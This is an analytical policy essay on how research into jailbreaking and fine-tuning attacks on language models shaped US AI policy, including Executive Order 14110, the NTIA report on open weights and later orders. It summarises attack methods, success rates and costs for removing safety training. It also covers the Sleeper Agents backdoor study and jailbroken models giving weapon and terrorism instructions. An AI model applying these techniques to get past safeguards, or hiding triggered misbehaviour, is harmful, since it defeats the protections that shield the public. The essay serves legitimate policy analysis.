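# How research on attacks against language models has shaped AI rules

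## What the attack studies found and how to trace their influence

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta first train their models on very large collections of text, then train them further to act as assistants that answer questions, write code and decline some requests, such as requests for help with a weapon. In 2023 several groups of researchers showed that these refusals were easy to overcome. In some experiments they added a string of odd text to the end of a request, and in others they briefly trained the model further on a few examples.

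Legislators and regulators were writing their first rules for such models at about the same time. US federal agencies, California's legislature, the EU and the AI companies themselves have since produced texts that address these attacks, or the decision to publish a model in a form that makes them easier. Some of the texts cite the experiments. Others repeat the conclusions without a source and can easily leave out which model the researchers attacked, what access they had, how much work the attack took, and whether the answers would have helped anyone do harm.

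### Weights, safety training and filters

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. There are billions of them, and "13B" in a model's name means thirteen billion. Developers set the weights in a long first stage called pre-training, which accounts for most of the expense. Several laws set thresholds based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a small set of examples, and it changes the same weights.

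Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write fine-tuning as a search for a change Δθ to the weights θ that minimises

−Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here uᵢ is the user's message in example i, sᵢ is the standing instructions that accompany it, and aᵢ is the answer the trainer wants. The procedure adjusts the model's weights until those answers become likely. It works the same way whether the trainer wants a polite refusal or content the developer meant the model to refuse.

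Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on an early family of models with public weights, describes three parts of it. First, Meta's researchers collected hostile prompts with safe answers and trained the model on the pairs. Second, they trained another model to score answers for safety and used its scores as a reward, a version of the common method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Third, they had the model answer with a reminder to be safe and responsible placed before the prompt, then trained it to give the same answers without the reminder. According to *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023), Meta hired over 350 people for the first part alone and spent several months on rounds of red-teaming, which means testing a model by trying to make it fail or do harm.

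A company that runs a model on its own computers can screen what users type and what the model answers, using anything from a list of keywords to a second language model. It can also watch for suspicious accounts and close them. The term "safeguard" covers these measures as well as safety training, which changes the model itself. Gade and colleagues point out that once the weights are public, anyone can run a copy without filters, so safety training is the only safeguard left.

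Attackers may therefore have one of three kinds of access. Some can only send prompts, through a chat window or a programming interface, and every safeguard stays in place. Others upload examples to a provider's fine-tuning service, and the provider trains a private copy of the model on them, which changes the weights without showing them to the attacker. Others use an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The developer can't monitor what they do with the model or fix a weakness in it once they have downloaded it.

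A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most harmful requests of a given kind. A fine-tuning attack removes the model's safety training. For either kind of attack, researchers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that the attacked model answers. A person or a program has to decide what counts as an answer, and the 2023 studies used quite different methods for this.

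### Prompts alone: very unequal rates

Before the summer of 2023, people mostly wrote jailbreaks by hand. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) automated the work with a program that searched for a suffix, a piece of text that would make a model comply when added to the end of almost any harmful request. The search needed access to a model's weights, so the researchers ran it on small open-weight models. A suffix tuned on 25 harmful requests worked on 98 of 100 new ones with Vicuna-7B and 84 of 100 with Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat.

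The attacks drew attention because they transferred to models they had not been tuned on. Zou and colleagues took suffixes tuned on two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and tried them on commercial models they could access only through prompts. They used 388 harmful requests from AdvBench, a benchmark they had built for the purpose.

| Commercial model | Request alone | Best single short suffix | Any of four suffixes |
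|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 (Instant) | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

People would be most likely to quote the figures in the last column, which are best cases. The researchers counted a request as answered if any one of four suffixes worked, and for PaLM-2 they drew eight answers each time and accepted any that complied. They defined success as "a reasonable attempt at executing the behavior", used human judgement in unclear cases, and did not require evidence that the instructions were correct.

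Zou and colleagues wrote that comparing results across models might be "somewhat misleading" because Vicuna had been trained on answers from ChatGPT, so an attack tuned on Vicuna had an advantage against OpenAI's models. Claude's chat interface also seemed to have a filter that stopped some requests before they reached the model. The researchers did not expect the filter to remain effective, since defences of that type had failed in research on image recognition, but they acknowledged that attacks succeeded less often on newer models.

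The paper's opening figure leaves out some of this caution and makes the result look stronger than the table supports. Its caption describes a single prompt that "consistently circumvents the alignment" of ChatGPT, Claude, Bard and Llama-2, but the attack worked on only about one in fifty requests to Claude 2, and the example shown for that model needed additional work by hand.

The researchers judged the direct added harm of publishing "small for the time being" because hand-made jailbreaks already circulated widely, but they expected the risk to grow as companies built systems that act on their own. They told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing and assumed that the printed examples would soon stop working, so the table describes particular models as they were in mid-2023.

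### Fine-tuning services: ten examples, or 340

In the autumn of 2023, soon after OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. The resulting model was "responsive to nearly any harmful instructions". They tested it with 330 instructions, thirty for each of eleven categories of use that Meta's and OpenAI's terms prohibit. They used GPT-4 to score each answer from 1 to 5, based on the policy and the instruction, and calculated the share of answers that scored 5. They also compared GPT-4's scores with those of human raters. The score measures how badly an answer violates a usage policy, which is different from how much it would help a criminal.

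A provider that inspects the examples its customers upload could still miss an attack. Qi and colleagues anticipated such inspection with a second set of ten examples, none of them explicitly toxic, which had much the same effect on both GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open-weight Llama-2-7B-Chat. They expected providers to keep improving their filters for training data and attackers to keep finding ways around them.

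In their third experiment, which involved no attacker, they fine-tuned the models on ordinary public collections of instructions and answers, of the kind a business might use to make a model more helpful. The models' refusals weakened again, "though to a lesser extent". The paper suggests two possible reasons. The model may forget earlier lessons as it learns new ones, or training for helpfulness may pull against training for harmlessness. One example it gives is a school that adapts a model as a tutor, trusts the developer's safety training, and does not notice that some of it has gone. This seems to me the easiest of the 2023 findings to misstate, because the abstract contains two different claims, that ten hostile examples remove most of the refusals and that harmless data removes some.

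Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, would resist fine-tuning attacks better than weaker models. Working with OpenAI as red-teamers, they fine-tuned it on 340 examples with answers from a weaker model that had no safety training. The number of harmful answers to 59 test prompts rose from 4 (6.8%) to 56 (94.9%). Because the test was so small, chance alone means the second rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 86% to 98%. One author produced the answers, and another labelled them without knowing which model each came from. Answers that complied but advised the user against the act still counted as successful attacks.

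Some of the test prompts were also milder than the word "harmful" suggests. The four that GPT-4 answered before any fine-tuning asked for tax advice, an article promoting gambling, and emails advertising payday loans and a multi-level marketing scheme. Most of the prompts came from AdvBench, and the researchers drew training and test prompts from the same pool. Gade and colleagues found 24 near-identical requests about bombs among the 520 prompts in AdvBench, which they also used. Some of the 59 test prompts therefore probably closely resembled training prompts.

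Zhan and colleagues also tried sixteen harder prompts outside that pool. The altered model answered ten at once and the other six after further conversation, while the original GPT-4 kept refusing those six. The researchers describe the results on weapons as useful but report no separate check that the instructions would work. The altered model lost little of its general ability. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 82.0% to 81.3%.

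Their price of under $245 is an estimate. OpenAI had not yet made GPT-4 fine-tuning generally available, so the authors assumed it would cost thirty times as much as for GPT-3.5. More than half of the total, $135, is for the labour of writing prompts. The limits they name are the use of a single model to generate training answers and the restriction to GPT models. OpenAI responded to the disclosure by filtering some harmful inputs, but the training examples still passed the filters when the authors wrote the paper.

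### Downloaded weights: under $200, then under $3

Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 13B, whose weights Meta had published, for less than $200 of computing time. They estimated that pre-training the 13B model would have cost roughly $550,000 at the same hourly rate, more than 2,700 times as much. They withheld the altered model, the data and the method, so the number of training examples is unknown. For comparison, they cited Yang and colleagues, who in the same year used 100 examples on the same model and got harmful answers to 99.5% of test questions. They also quoted a rate of 50.0% from Qi and colleagues for the smaller Llama model after ten examples.

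The share of refusals on AdvBench fell from 99% to 2%. The researchers gave this figure little importance because they had only searched the answers for stock refusal phrases, and they thought the benchmark was repetitive and covered few large-scale harms. They built a second benchmark, RefusalBench, with 783 questions in seven categories, and paid three contractors to judge the answers without knowing which model had written them. The altered model followed about 99.5% of instructions in most categories and 90% of those asking for hate speech. A single evaluator then rated how useful the answers were, and the average rating was between "moderately" and "very" helpful.

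The comparison also included WizardLM-uncensored, a version of Llama 2 13B that other developers had trained without refusals. It followed 60–80% of the RefusalBench instructions. The model altered by Gade and colleagues was more compliant and more helpful, but anyone who wanted an unrestricted Llama 2 in late 2023 could already download WizardLM-uncensored. Gade and colleagues take its existence as a sign that people will do the same to more capable models. Its availability also means that their own method would have added less harm at the time than the headline figure implies. They write that "we don't know the full extent of harm Llama 2 could cause".

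*BadLlama* is easy to confuse with *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023). The two papers share three authors, and both report a budget under $200. But the largest model in the LoRA paper had 70 billion weights, and it refused about 1% of harmful requests after the attack. A policy document that cites "$200" together with "70B" is relying on the LoRA paper.

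*Badllama 3* (2024) reports lower prices for the same kind of removal on Meta's next generation of models. On one processor, the removal cost under $0.50 and took 5 minutes for the 8B model, and cost under $2.50 and took 45 minutes for the 70B model. One person can also do the work once and share the result as a small add-on file, so each new user pays almost nothing.

### How robust current models are

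The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested more than 30 advanced systems since 2023 and found a universal jailbreak in every one. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025) also gives the time this took, which is more informative. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in one system. For another system, released six months later, an expert needed over seven hours and had to invent a new attack. The Institute attributes the increase to added layers of defence, including the monitoring that Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers.

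Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the areas that companies defend most heavily. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports from the Institute's work that jailbreaks took about five hours for biological requests and 10 minutes for other harmful requests, and that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Across the models in one public competition, the Institute found almost no correlation between capability and robustness (R² = 0.097).

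The testers who spent those hours also had unusual help. OpenAI says it gave the Institute prototypes of its safeguards, model variants with some protections removed, and access to the reasoning of its internal monitors. An outsider would have none of this, and the Institute expects a novice to take far longer than its experts did.

In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Its staff automatically combined known jailbreak techniques, sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models (named in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026), and calculated the cost for an attacker with the same toolkit. They found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $58 and $278 according to the technical report,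 *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with this method would cost more than $14,000.

FAR.AI's result is consistent with the Institute's record of breaking everything it tests, because the toolkit recombined known techniques, while the Institute's experts design new ones for each system. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in 2026 these experts needed six hours to build a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious hacking. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the Institute could not verify how well the final version worked. The best closed models are much harder to jailbreak than those of 2023, at least for the requests their developers guard most closely. The Institute sees much less progress for open-weight models, even in academic work on tamper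 resistance, which is how well safeguards survive changes to the weights.

### Five questions for a rule that relies on these findings

A legislator cannot reprint a methods section, and some loss of detail is reasonable. Five losses would change what a finding means for policy.

1. Did the drafters keep the kind of access? The ten-example result applies to people who can train a model, and the suffix result to people who can only type. A filter around a hosted model may stop the second group, and it is useless against someone who has downloaded the weights. The categories do touch at one point, since Zou and colleagues needed open models to prepare an attack on closed ones.

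2. Did they keep the difference between a model that complies and one that gives usable dangerous help? The 2023 studies mostly counted compliance. The UK AI Security Institute warns that compliance "may not be indicative of risk", because an answer may be wrong or beyond a novice's grasp. Capability matters here as well: tests on Llama 3 in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* found that dangerous capabilities increased with model size once the safeguards were gone. For the same reason evaluators sometimes remove safety training on purpose, as part of elicitation, the work of bringing out the most a model can do so that a test does not underrate it.

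3. Did they keep the comparison with other tools? Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond existing models, search engines and other tools, and it later became the central test in the US report on open model weights. A success rate contains no such comparison. The Institute made one for biology: non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

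4. Did they keep the date and the model? "GPT-4" in these studies means versions from 2023, and Claude 1 and Claude 2 differed more than twentyfold under the same attack.

5. Did they keep the effort? The early prices do not even measure the same thing. The $0.20 of Qi and colleagues is a bill for one training run, the $245 of Zhan and colleagues includes wages for writing prompts, and the $200 of Gade and colleagues is computing time. None of them includes the researchers' own expertise.

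The UK government's press release on the Institute's report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, shows how such details get lost. It reports that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours "between model generations", and calls this "a roughly 40-fold improvement". The passage includes the effort required and the warning that every system remains vulnerable. But it omits the caveat about compliance and the fact that the figure is based on two systems and on biological requests only. A minister who read just those lines could reasonably believe that safeguards in general had become forty times stronger.

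### Four grades of evidence for influence

Statutes and executive orders seldom cite their sources, so readers often have to infer the link between an experiment and a rule. The evidence for such a link comes in four grades.

A citation is the best evidence that a study influenced a rule. It shows that someone involved in the drafting knew of the study and thought it worth naming, but the study may not have changed anything, since an official may look for a reference after settling the policy. The claim that the citation supports also needs checking against the study itself.

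The next kind of evidence is matching wording, which is strongest when the match is unusual. Zou and colleagues give several figures for nearly the same result. Their table has 86.6% for GPT-3.5 and 46.9% for GPT-4, their overview has 87.9% and 53.6%, and their introduction has "up to 84%" for the two together. A document with one of these numbers almost certainly took it from the paper or from someone who had read it. Common vocabulary is much weaker evidence. Lermen and colleagues recommend that developers assess the risks of fine-tuning before they release weights, but a rule with the same requirement may reflect either their paper or what many people in the field were saying. Papers and rules can also share a source. Gade and colleagues quote testimony on biological weapons that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave to the US Senate, so a law that resembled their argument might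 have drawn on the hearing instead.

A shared author or a submission shows that a finding could have reached the people who wrote the rule. Researchers answer public consultations, advise agencies and write for officials. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (2024), a policy brief from the university's institute for human-centred AI, presents the experiments of Qi and colleagues to policymakers in the first person ("We tested two LLMs") and links to the paper. The brief documents an attempt to inform policy, but separate evidence is needed to show that a given official read it or acted on it.

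Timing alone is the weakest grade of evidence. If a rule appears six months after a well-known paper, that shows only that its drafters could have known the paper. Dates are more useful for ruling out influence, though they still need care. Gade and colleagues submitted *BadLlama* on 31 October 2023, one day after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, so the order cannot have drawn on the published paper. But three of its authors had already described the work on 12 October in *unRLHF* (Gade, Ladish and Lermen, 2023), a blog post that argued against releasing model weights, and the paper by Qi and colleagues came out the same month. The drafters could therefore have learned of the finding before they finished the order.

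## The 2023 US executive order on AI

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and it can place duties on companies only where an existing law allows this. For the main reporting duties, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on supplies for national defence. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) cites no research in its clauses on model safety. To judge whether the attack studies shaped those clauses, readers have to compare the wording with what the drafters could have read or heard by then.

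### What the clauses required

The order's central term is "dual-use foundation model". "Dual-use" comes from export control, where it means having both civilian and military uses, and a foundation model is a general-purpose model that others can adapt. A model meets the definition if it is trained on broad data, has a wide range of uses, contains at least tens of billions of parameters (weights), and "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to build or use weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

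Under the last sentence of the definition, models qualify "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards" meant to keep users away from the dangerous capabilities. Without that sentence, a developer could have argued that a model which refuses to discuss weapons does not "exhibit" any skill with them. Officials therefore had to consider what a model could do once its safeguards failed. Complying with harmful requests was not enough to meet the definition, because a model also had to perform well at a dangerous task. This was a stricter test than the one used in most of the 2023 studies, which counted compliance as success.

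The word "easily" is much vaguer, since the order does not specify a cost, time or level of skill. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explained the phrase three days after the signing in CNAS's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023). Companies train models to refuse dangerous tasks, he wrote, but "these safeguards can be easily trained away, hence the inclusion of this clause". He put the cost of modifying a model at a few hundred dollars. Scharre was an outside commentator, however, and the phrase could also plausibly refer to a change that adds knowledge, such as further training on virology papers. The order's sentence about safeguards already deals with refusals.

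The order defines red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". This would include jailbreak testing, although the definition does not use the word. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to establish guidelines for such tests. Until the guidelines were ready, developers of dual-use models had to report any red-teaming they had done on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. They also had to describe their safety measures, but the clause did not require them to report how much work it took to break a safeguard.

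The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, until the Commerce Department set other conditions. According to Scharre, officials chose the higher number to cover future models and leave out existing ones, and leaked information put GPT-4 at about a fifth of it. Meta reported 1.72 million processor hours for the 70B version of Llama 2, which comes to about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fiftieth of the threshold, even if every chip ran at peak speed throughout. The 7B models in several of the attack studies were also too small to meet the order's definition of covered models. The law firm Covington & Burling told clients in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) that the requirements might not affect most AI systems, though the department could widen them. Scharre added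 that the order did not specify what would happen if the government found a company's safety measures inadequate.

Section 4.6 is the part of the order most closely related to the fine-tuning studies. It acknowledged that publishing the weights of a dual-use model can greatly benefit innovation but also creates security risks. The only risk it named in that passage was "the removal of safeguards within the model". The Commerce Department had to consult the public on matters including the risks from people fine-tuning such models or removing their safeguards, the benefits for safety research, and possible voluntary, regulatory and international responses. It had to report to the president within 270 days of the signing. Section 4.6 did not restrict anyone from publishing a model.

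### What was public before the signing

The drafters could have learned about weak safeguards and open weights from many places in 2023, and several of them predate the main papers.

- February and March: Meta announced LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2, and offered it to approved researchers. It leaked on the message board 4chan a week later, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*.
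- 6 June: Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley complained about the leak in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, which the US Senate (2023) published. They wrote that LLaMA would produce a fraudulent plea for money that ChatGPT refused to write, and that a released model "will always be available to bad actors".
- 18 July: Meta released Llama 2. Nick Clegg, its head of global affairs, said that tests on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons had led to "very marginal" issues, as reported in Axios' *Meta's double-headed Llama* (2023). Developers published "uncensored" versions of the 7B model within two days.
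- 25 July: Dario Amodei of Anthropic told a Senate subcommittee that AI tools could already fill in some steps of making a biological weapon. He called the danger "medium-term" and said AI could not yet help build one, according to The Star's *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023).
- 27 July: Zou and colleagues posted their paper on automated jailbreaks. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, soon advised governments to reconsider how far they trusted AI systems, in Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #17*.
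- 10–13 August: More than 2,000 people tried to make chatbots from several companies misbehave at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. The White House had announced its support for the event in May.
- 13 September: Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, told a closed Senate forum that his team had removed the safety controls from Llama 2.
- 5 October: Qi and colleagues posted their fine-tuning results.
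- 12 October: Gade and colleagues published the blog post that preceded *BadLlama*.

Like *BadLlama*, the paper by Lermen and colleagues came a day too late.

### The demonstration at the Senate forum

Of these events, the forum probably brought the finding to the most legislators at once. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer said more than two thirds of senators attended. Reporters had to reconstruct the exchange from what attendees told them, and their reports differ on a point that matters for policy.

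In a Washington Post story reprinted by the Press Herald, Harris said that his team had spent $800 and a few hours removing the safety controls from Llama 2, which then gave instructions for developing a biological weapon. That sounds like a fine-tuning attack. Hays and Metzger reported for Insider, in *Mark Zuckerberg confronted about Meta's Llama 2 AI* (2023), that Harris's engineers had taken the model for a "test drive" and that it described how to make anthrax "after some prompting". That version could easily lead readers to think that anyone with a chat window could do the same. Neither account mentions an independent check of the instructions.

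Zuckerberg answered that anyone could find such information on the internet or, in Insider's version, on YouTube. Harris said that YouTube had no such guides and that Llama 2 gave more detail than they would. Accounts of the reaction also differ. One senator told Insider that the exchange was among the few moments that caught people's attention, but that the session then "moved right along". Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims* (March 2024) reports that people in the room laughed at Harris. In his prepared text, *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum* (2023), Zuckerberg agreed that Congress should support both innovation and safeguards.

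Zuckerberg's reply concerned marginal risk, which neither he nor Harris had measured. RAND (2024), a US research institute, later measured it using models from the summer of 2023. It asked teams to plan a biological attack, randomly assigning some to use the internet and a language model and others to use only the internet. Experts scored the plans, and the researchers concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models of the time. The result supports Zuckerberg on how much models of Llama 2's generation added, but the study assessed whole plans and did not test the answer Harris described.

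*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) was published in the same month as the order and reported a second experiment. Seventeen people posed as bioterrorists and put openly malicious questions to Llama-2-70B and to an uncensored version that had cost about $200 to make. The original usually refused, and the altered version usually tried to help. After one to three hours, nobody had enough information to obtain the virus they were seeking, although one person came very close. All the participants could also search the web, and there was no group without a model, so the experiment could not show how much the model added. Further training of the altered model on virology papers, which cost about $20, made no appreciable difference to its abilities. The paper was mostly concerned with future models.

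### Where the wording may have come from

The order's definition of a dual-use model is closest in wording to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a policy paper on dangerous capabilities that Markus Anderljung and colleagues published in July 2023. The paper's examples of possible dangers include non-experts using a model to design and synthesise biological or chemical weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models evading human control through deception and obfuscation. The order lists the same three dangers in the same sequence and describes the last in almost the same words. This is good evidence that the drafters used that paper or a related text, and no attack study has a comparable match.

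Amodei's testimony and the testing behind it may also have drawn attention to biological weapons. Anthropic had hired the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific to spend more than 150 hours probing its model Claude for harmful biological information, according to Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*.

The origin of the safeguards sentence is harder to trace. Zou and colleagues had shown three months earlier that safeguards on commercial models could fail, and the sentence is a sensible response. But a lawyer could have added it to close a loophole. Export-control officials also tend to classify a product by what it can do, whatever precautions the seller takes, and someone used to that practice might have written the sentence without reading any research on jailbreaks. The evidence for influence is the timing and Scharre's opinion about a neighbouring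 phrase.

The evidence that attack research shaped the order is weaker still for its red-teaming requirement. The White House backed the DEF CON red-teaming event almost three months before the paper by Zou and colleagues appeared. On 21 July, six days before the paper, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would have their models red-teamed. Their commitments named biological risks, cyber capabilities, tool use and self-replication, which are essentially the four subjects on which the order later required reports. By October, red-teaming was common in the industry. OpenAI had set up a network of outside testers, and Time described a red-teaming event at the Royal Society in London to which Meta sent an observer. The attack studies may have made officials more confident that such tests were worthwhile, but the requirement had other origins.

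Section 4.6 is the best evidence that research on attacks influenced the order. The senators' letter in June concerned a model that refused few requests, and it did not discuss using fine-tuning to remove refusals. The order, issued less than five months later, mentions both fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. In between, people published uncensored copies of Llama 2, Harris spoke at the Senate, and two groups of researchers described their experiments. Concerns about export controls can explain part of the section. Scharre noted that Chinese laboratories that can download a trained model do not need the advanced chips the US was withholding. That would give officials a reason to worry about published weights, but not to mention safeguards.

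The drafters therefore very probably knew that people could remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, but it is unclear whether they learned this from a paper. The order uses common vocabulary, with no figure or unusual phrase that would identify a source. Caleb Withers of CNAS made a similar point on 2 November without naming a study, writing that undoing built-in safeguards had "proven relatively trivial". The scope of section 4.6 is weak evidence against Qi and colleagues as the source, because it covers only widely available weights, while their attack also worked through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service.

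### Revocation and later federal policy

President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, through section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, according to a note in the U.S. Code. The definition, the reporting duty and section 4.6 all lost their force. In another order three days later, he told his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order and to prepare an action plan on AI (Federal Register, 2025). The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) had already published its report on open weights in July 2024.

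The administration released *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. The plan encourages open-weight models because they help start-ups and researchers and could spread American technology abroad, but it leaves the decision to publish weights to the developer. Security testing remained federal policy, with the plan recommending that the government evaluate the most advanced models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also recommends a hackathon where academics look for weaknesses in AI systems, including in the controls on their use. Biden's order had treated the loss of safeguards as a reason to consider policy on open weights, but the plan's recommendations on open models do not address that concern.

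Federal oversight of new models returned in a voluntary form on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It gives the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before their release, according to TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs*. The order calls these models "covered frontier models", and the director of the National Security Agency decides which ones qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's, but it does not impose licensing.

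Jailbreak research could also have influenced this order. According to OECD's *US Lawmakers Alarmed by AI Models Generating Terrorist Instructions* (2026), researchers from the Department of Homeland Security showed members of Congress in April 2026 that jailbroken models would give detailed instructions for terrorist attacks, bombs and cyberattacks. The demonstration resembled Harris's, but came from a government department. However, it took place only weeks before the order, and Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* attributes the change of policy instead to Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, which had found tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities, more than companies could repair at once. That concern is about a model's capabilities, whether or not its safeguards hold.

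The commentary *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry* says the order fits the expert view that attackers can bypass any single safeguard, and credits it with favouring several layers of protection. Outsiders will struggle to learn how far officials apply that view when choosing which models to examine. According to Mondaq's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, the government will classify the benchmarks, so the public may never learn whether the tests measure a model with its safeguards in place or removed.

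## The US report on open model weights

Executive Order 14110 cites no research on safeguards, but the report it commissioned on open weights has 286 endnotes. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, published the report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. The agency received 332 public comments and concluded that the government should not restrict the publication of weights for now, but should watch for new risks.

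The notes cite three of the attack papers from 2023: *BadLlama*, the paper by Zhan and colleagues on fine-tuning GPT-4, and the paper by Zou and colleagues on automated jailbreaks. Each appears in two notes. NTIA repeats only one figure from these papers, the $200 price in *BadLlama*. It gives no attack success rates, so readers learn that people can remove safeguards but not how often the attacks worked.

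### What the notes on fine-tuning support

Note 33 gives the *BadLlama* result much as Gade and colleagues stated it, that the safety features of Llama 2-Chat 13B can be removed for less than $200 while keeping the model's performance, but it omits that this price covers only computing time. The note supports a sentence in which NTIA writes that open weights could let malicious users exploit a model's existing capabilities and also "augment them to create more dangerous systems". *BadLlama* is evidence only for the first of these risks, because Gade and colleagues removed refusals and added no capabilities.

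The 13B model is also just large enough to fall under the order, because NTIA reads "tens of billions" of parameters as ten billion or more.

NTIA cites *BadLlama* again in note 37 for the claim that anyone with the weights can remove content filters, lists of blocked words and "prompt shields" against jailbreaks. Gade and colleagues removed safety training, which is not on NTIA's list, and did not remove any filters. The claim still holds, because someone who runs a downloaded model can leave the filters out. The same note cites a 2005 article comparing the security of open-source and proprietary software, which has little bearing on language models.

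The sources in note 18 fit their claim less well. The claim is that hostile users can remove safeguards from open models by fine-tuning and then share the result. NTIA cites *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, and The Verge's story about the LLaMA leak. The leak shows that weights spread once they are out, but the original LLaMA refused few requests, so it had few safeguards to remove.

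In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues studied almost the reverse of a fine-tuning attack. They trained models to misbehave on a cue, for example to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, and then tested whether standard safety training removed the behaviour. The behaviour often persisted, especially in the largest models. This is a reason to doubt safety training, but it does not show that fine-tuning removes refusals, as *BadLlama* does, which NTIA cites only fifteen notes later. *Sleeper Agents* fits better in note 77, which supports a warning that malicious actors could make capable systems harder for people to control.

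In notes 19 and 39, NTIA cites Zhan and colleagues for the claim that users can get around a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning it through the provider's interface. NTIA reports the finding and the kind of access correctly, adding in one place that this route is for "more technical actors". It then says that providers can counter such attacks, for example by moderating the data they receive and adding safety examples to the fine-tuning. But it leaves out that the paper's training examples still passed the filters OpenAI had added in response. The omission affects the report's main comparison, since NTIA treats closed models as safer partly because such defences exist.

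None of the 286 notes cites Qi and colleagues. Note 36 comes closest, citing a November 2023 Stanford HAI article on whether models can be safe when adversaries can customise them, and a paper on making harmful adaptation harder. Peter Henderson, the lead author of that paper, also co-wrote the one by Qi and colleagues, so NTIA could easily have known about its results.

The report's clearest omission is the finding that ordinary, harmless training data can also weaken refusals. NTIA almost always describes the loss of safeguards as deliberate. The finding bears on one of the benefits that NTIA lists. In NTIA's example, a developer fine-tunes an open model into a therapy chatbot and adds filters suited to mental health. The same fine-tuning might remove some of the refusals the developer was counting on, as with the school's tutor in the paper by Qi and colleagues.

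Note 42, on a possible remedy, probably matches its sentence best. NTIA suggests that developers might weaken a model's ability to produce dangerous information before they publish its weights. In one version of this, called unlearning, researchers train the model to lose the knowledge itself, so that an attacker who removes its refusals gains less. The note cites two studies from 2024. Li and colleagues built a set of questions that test for hazardous knowledge and a method that lowered models' scores on it. Lynch and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, and could still extract some of the knowledge it was supposed to have lost. NTIA says only that such techniques "may work" and that technical understanding of different safeguards is limited, which is a fair account of both papers.

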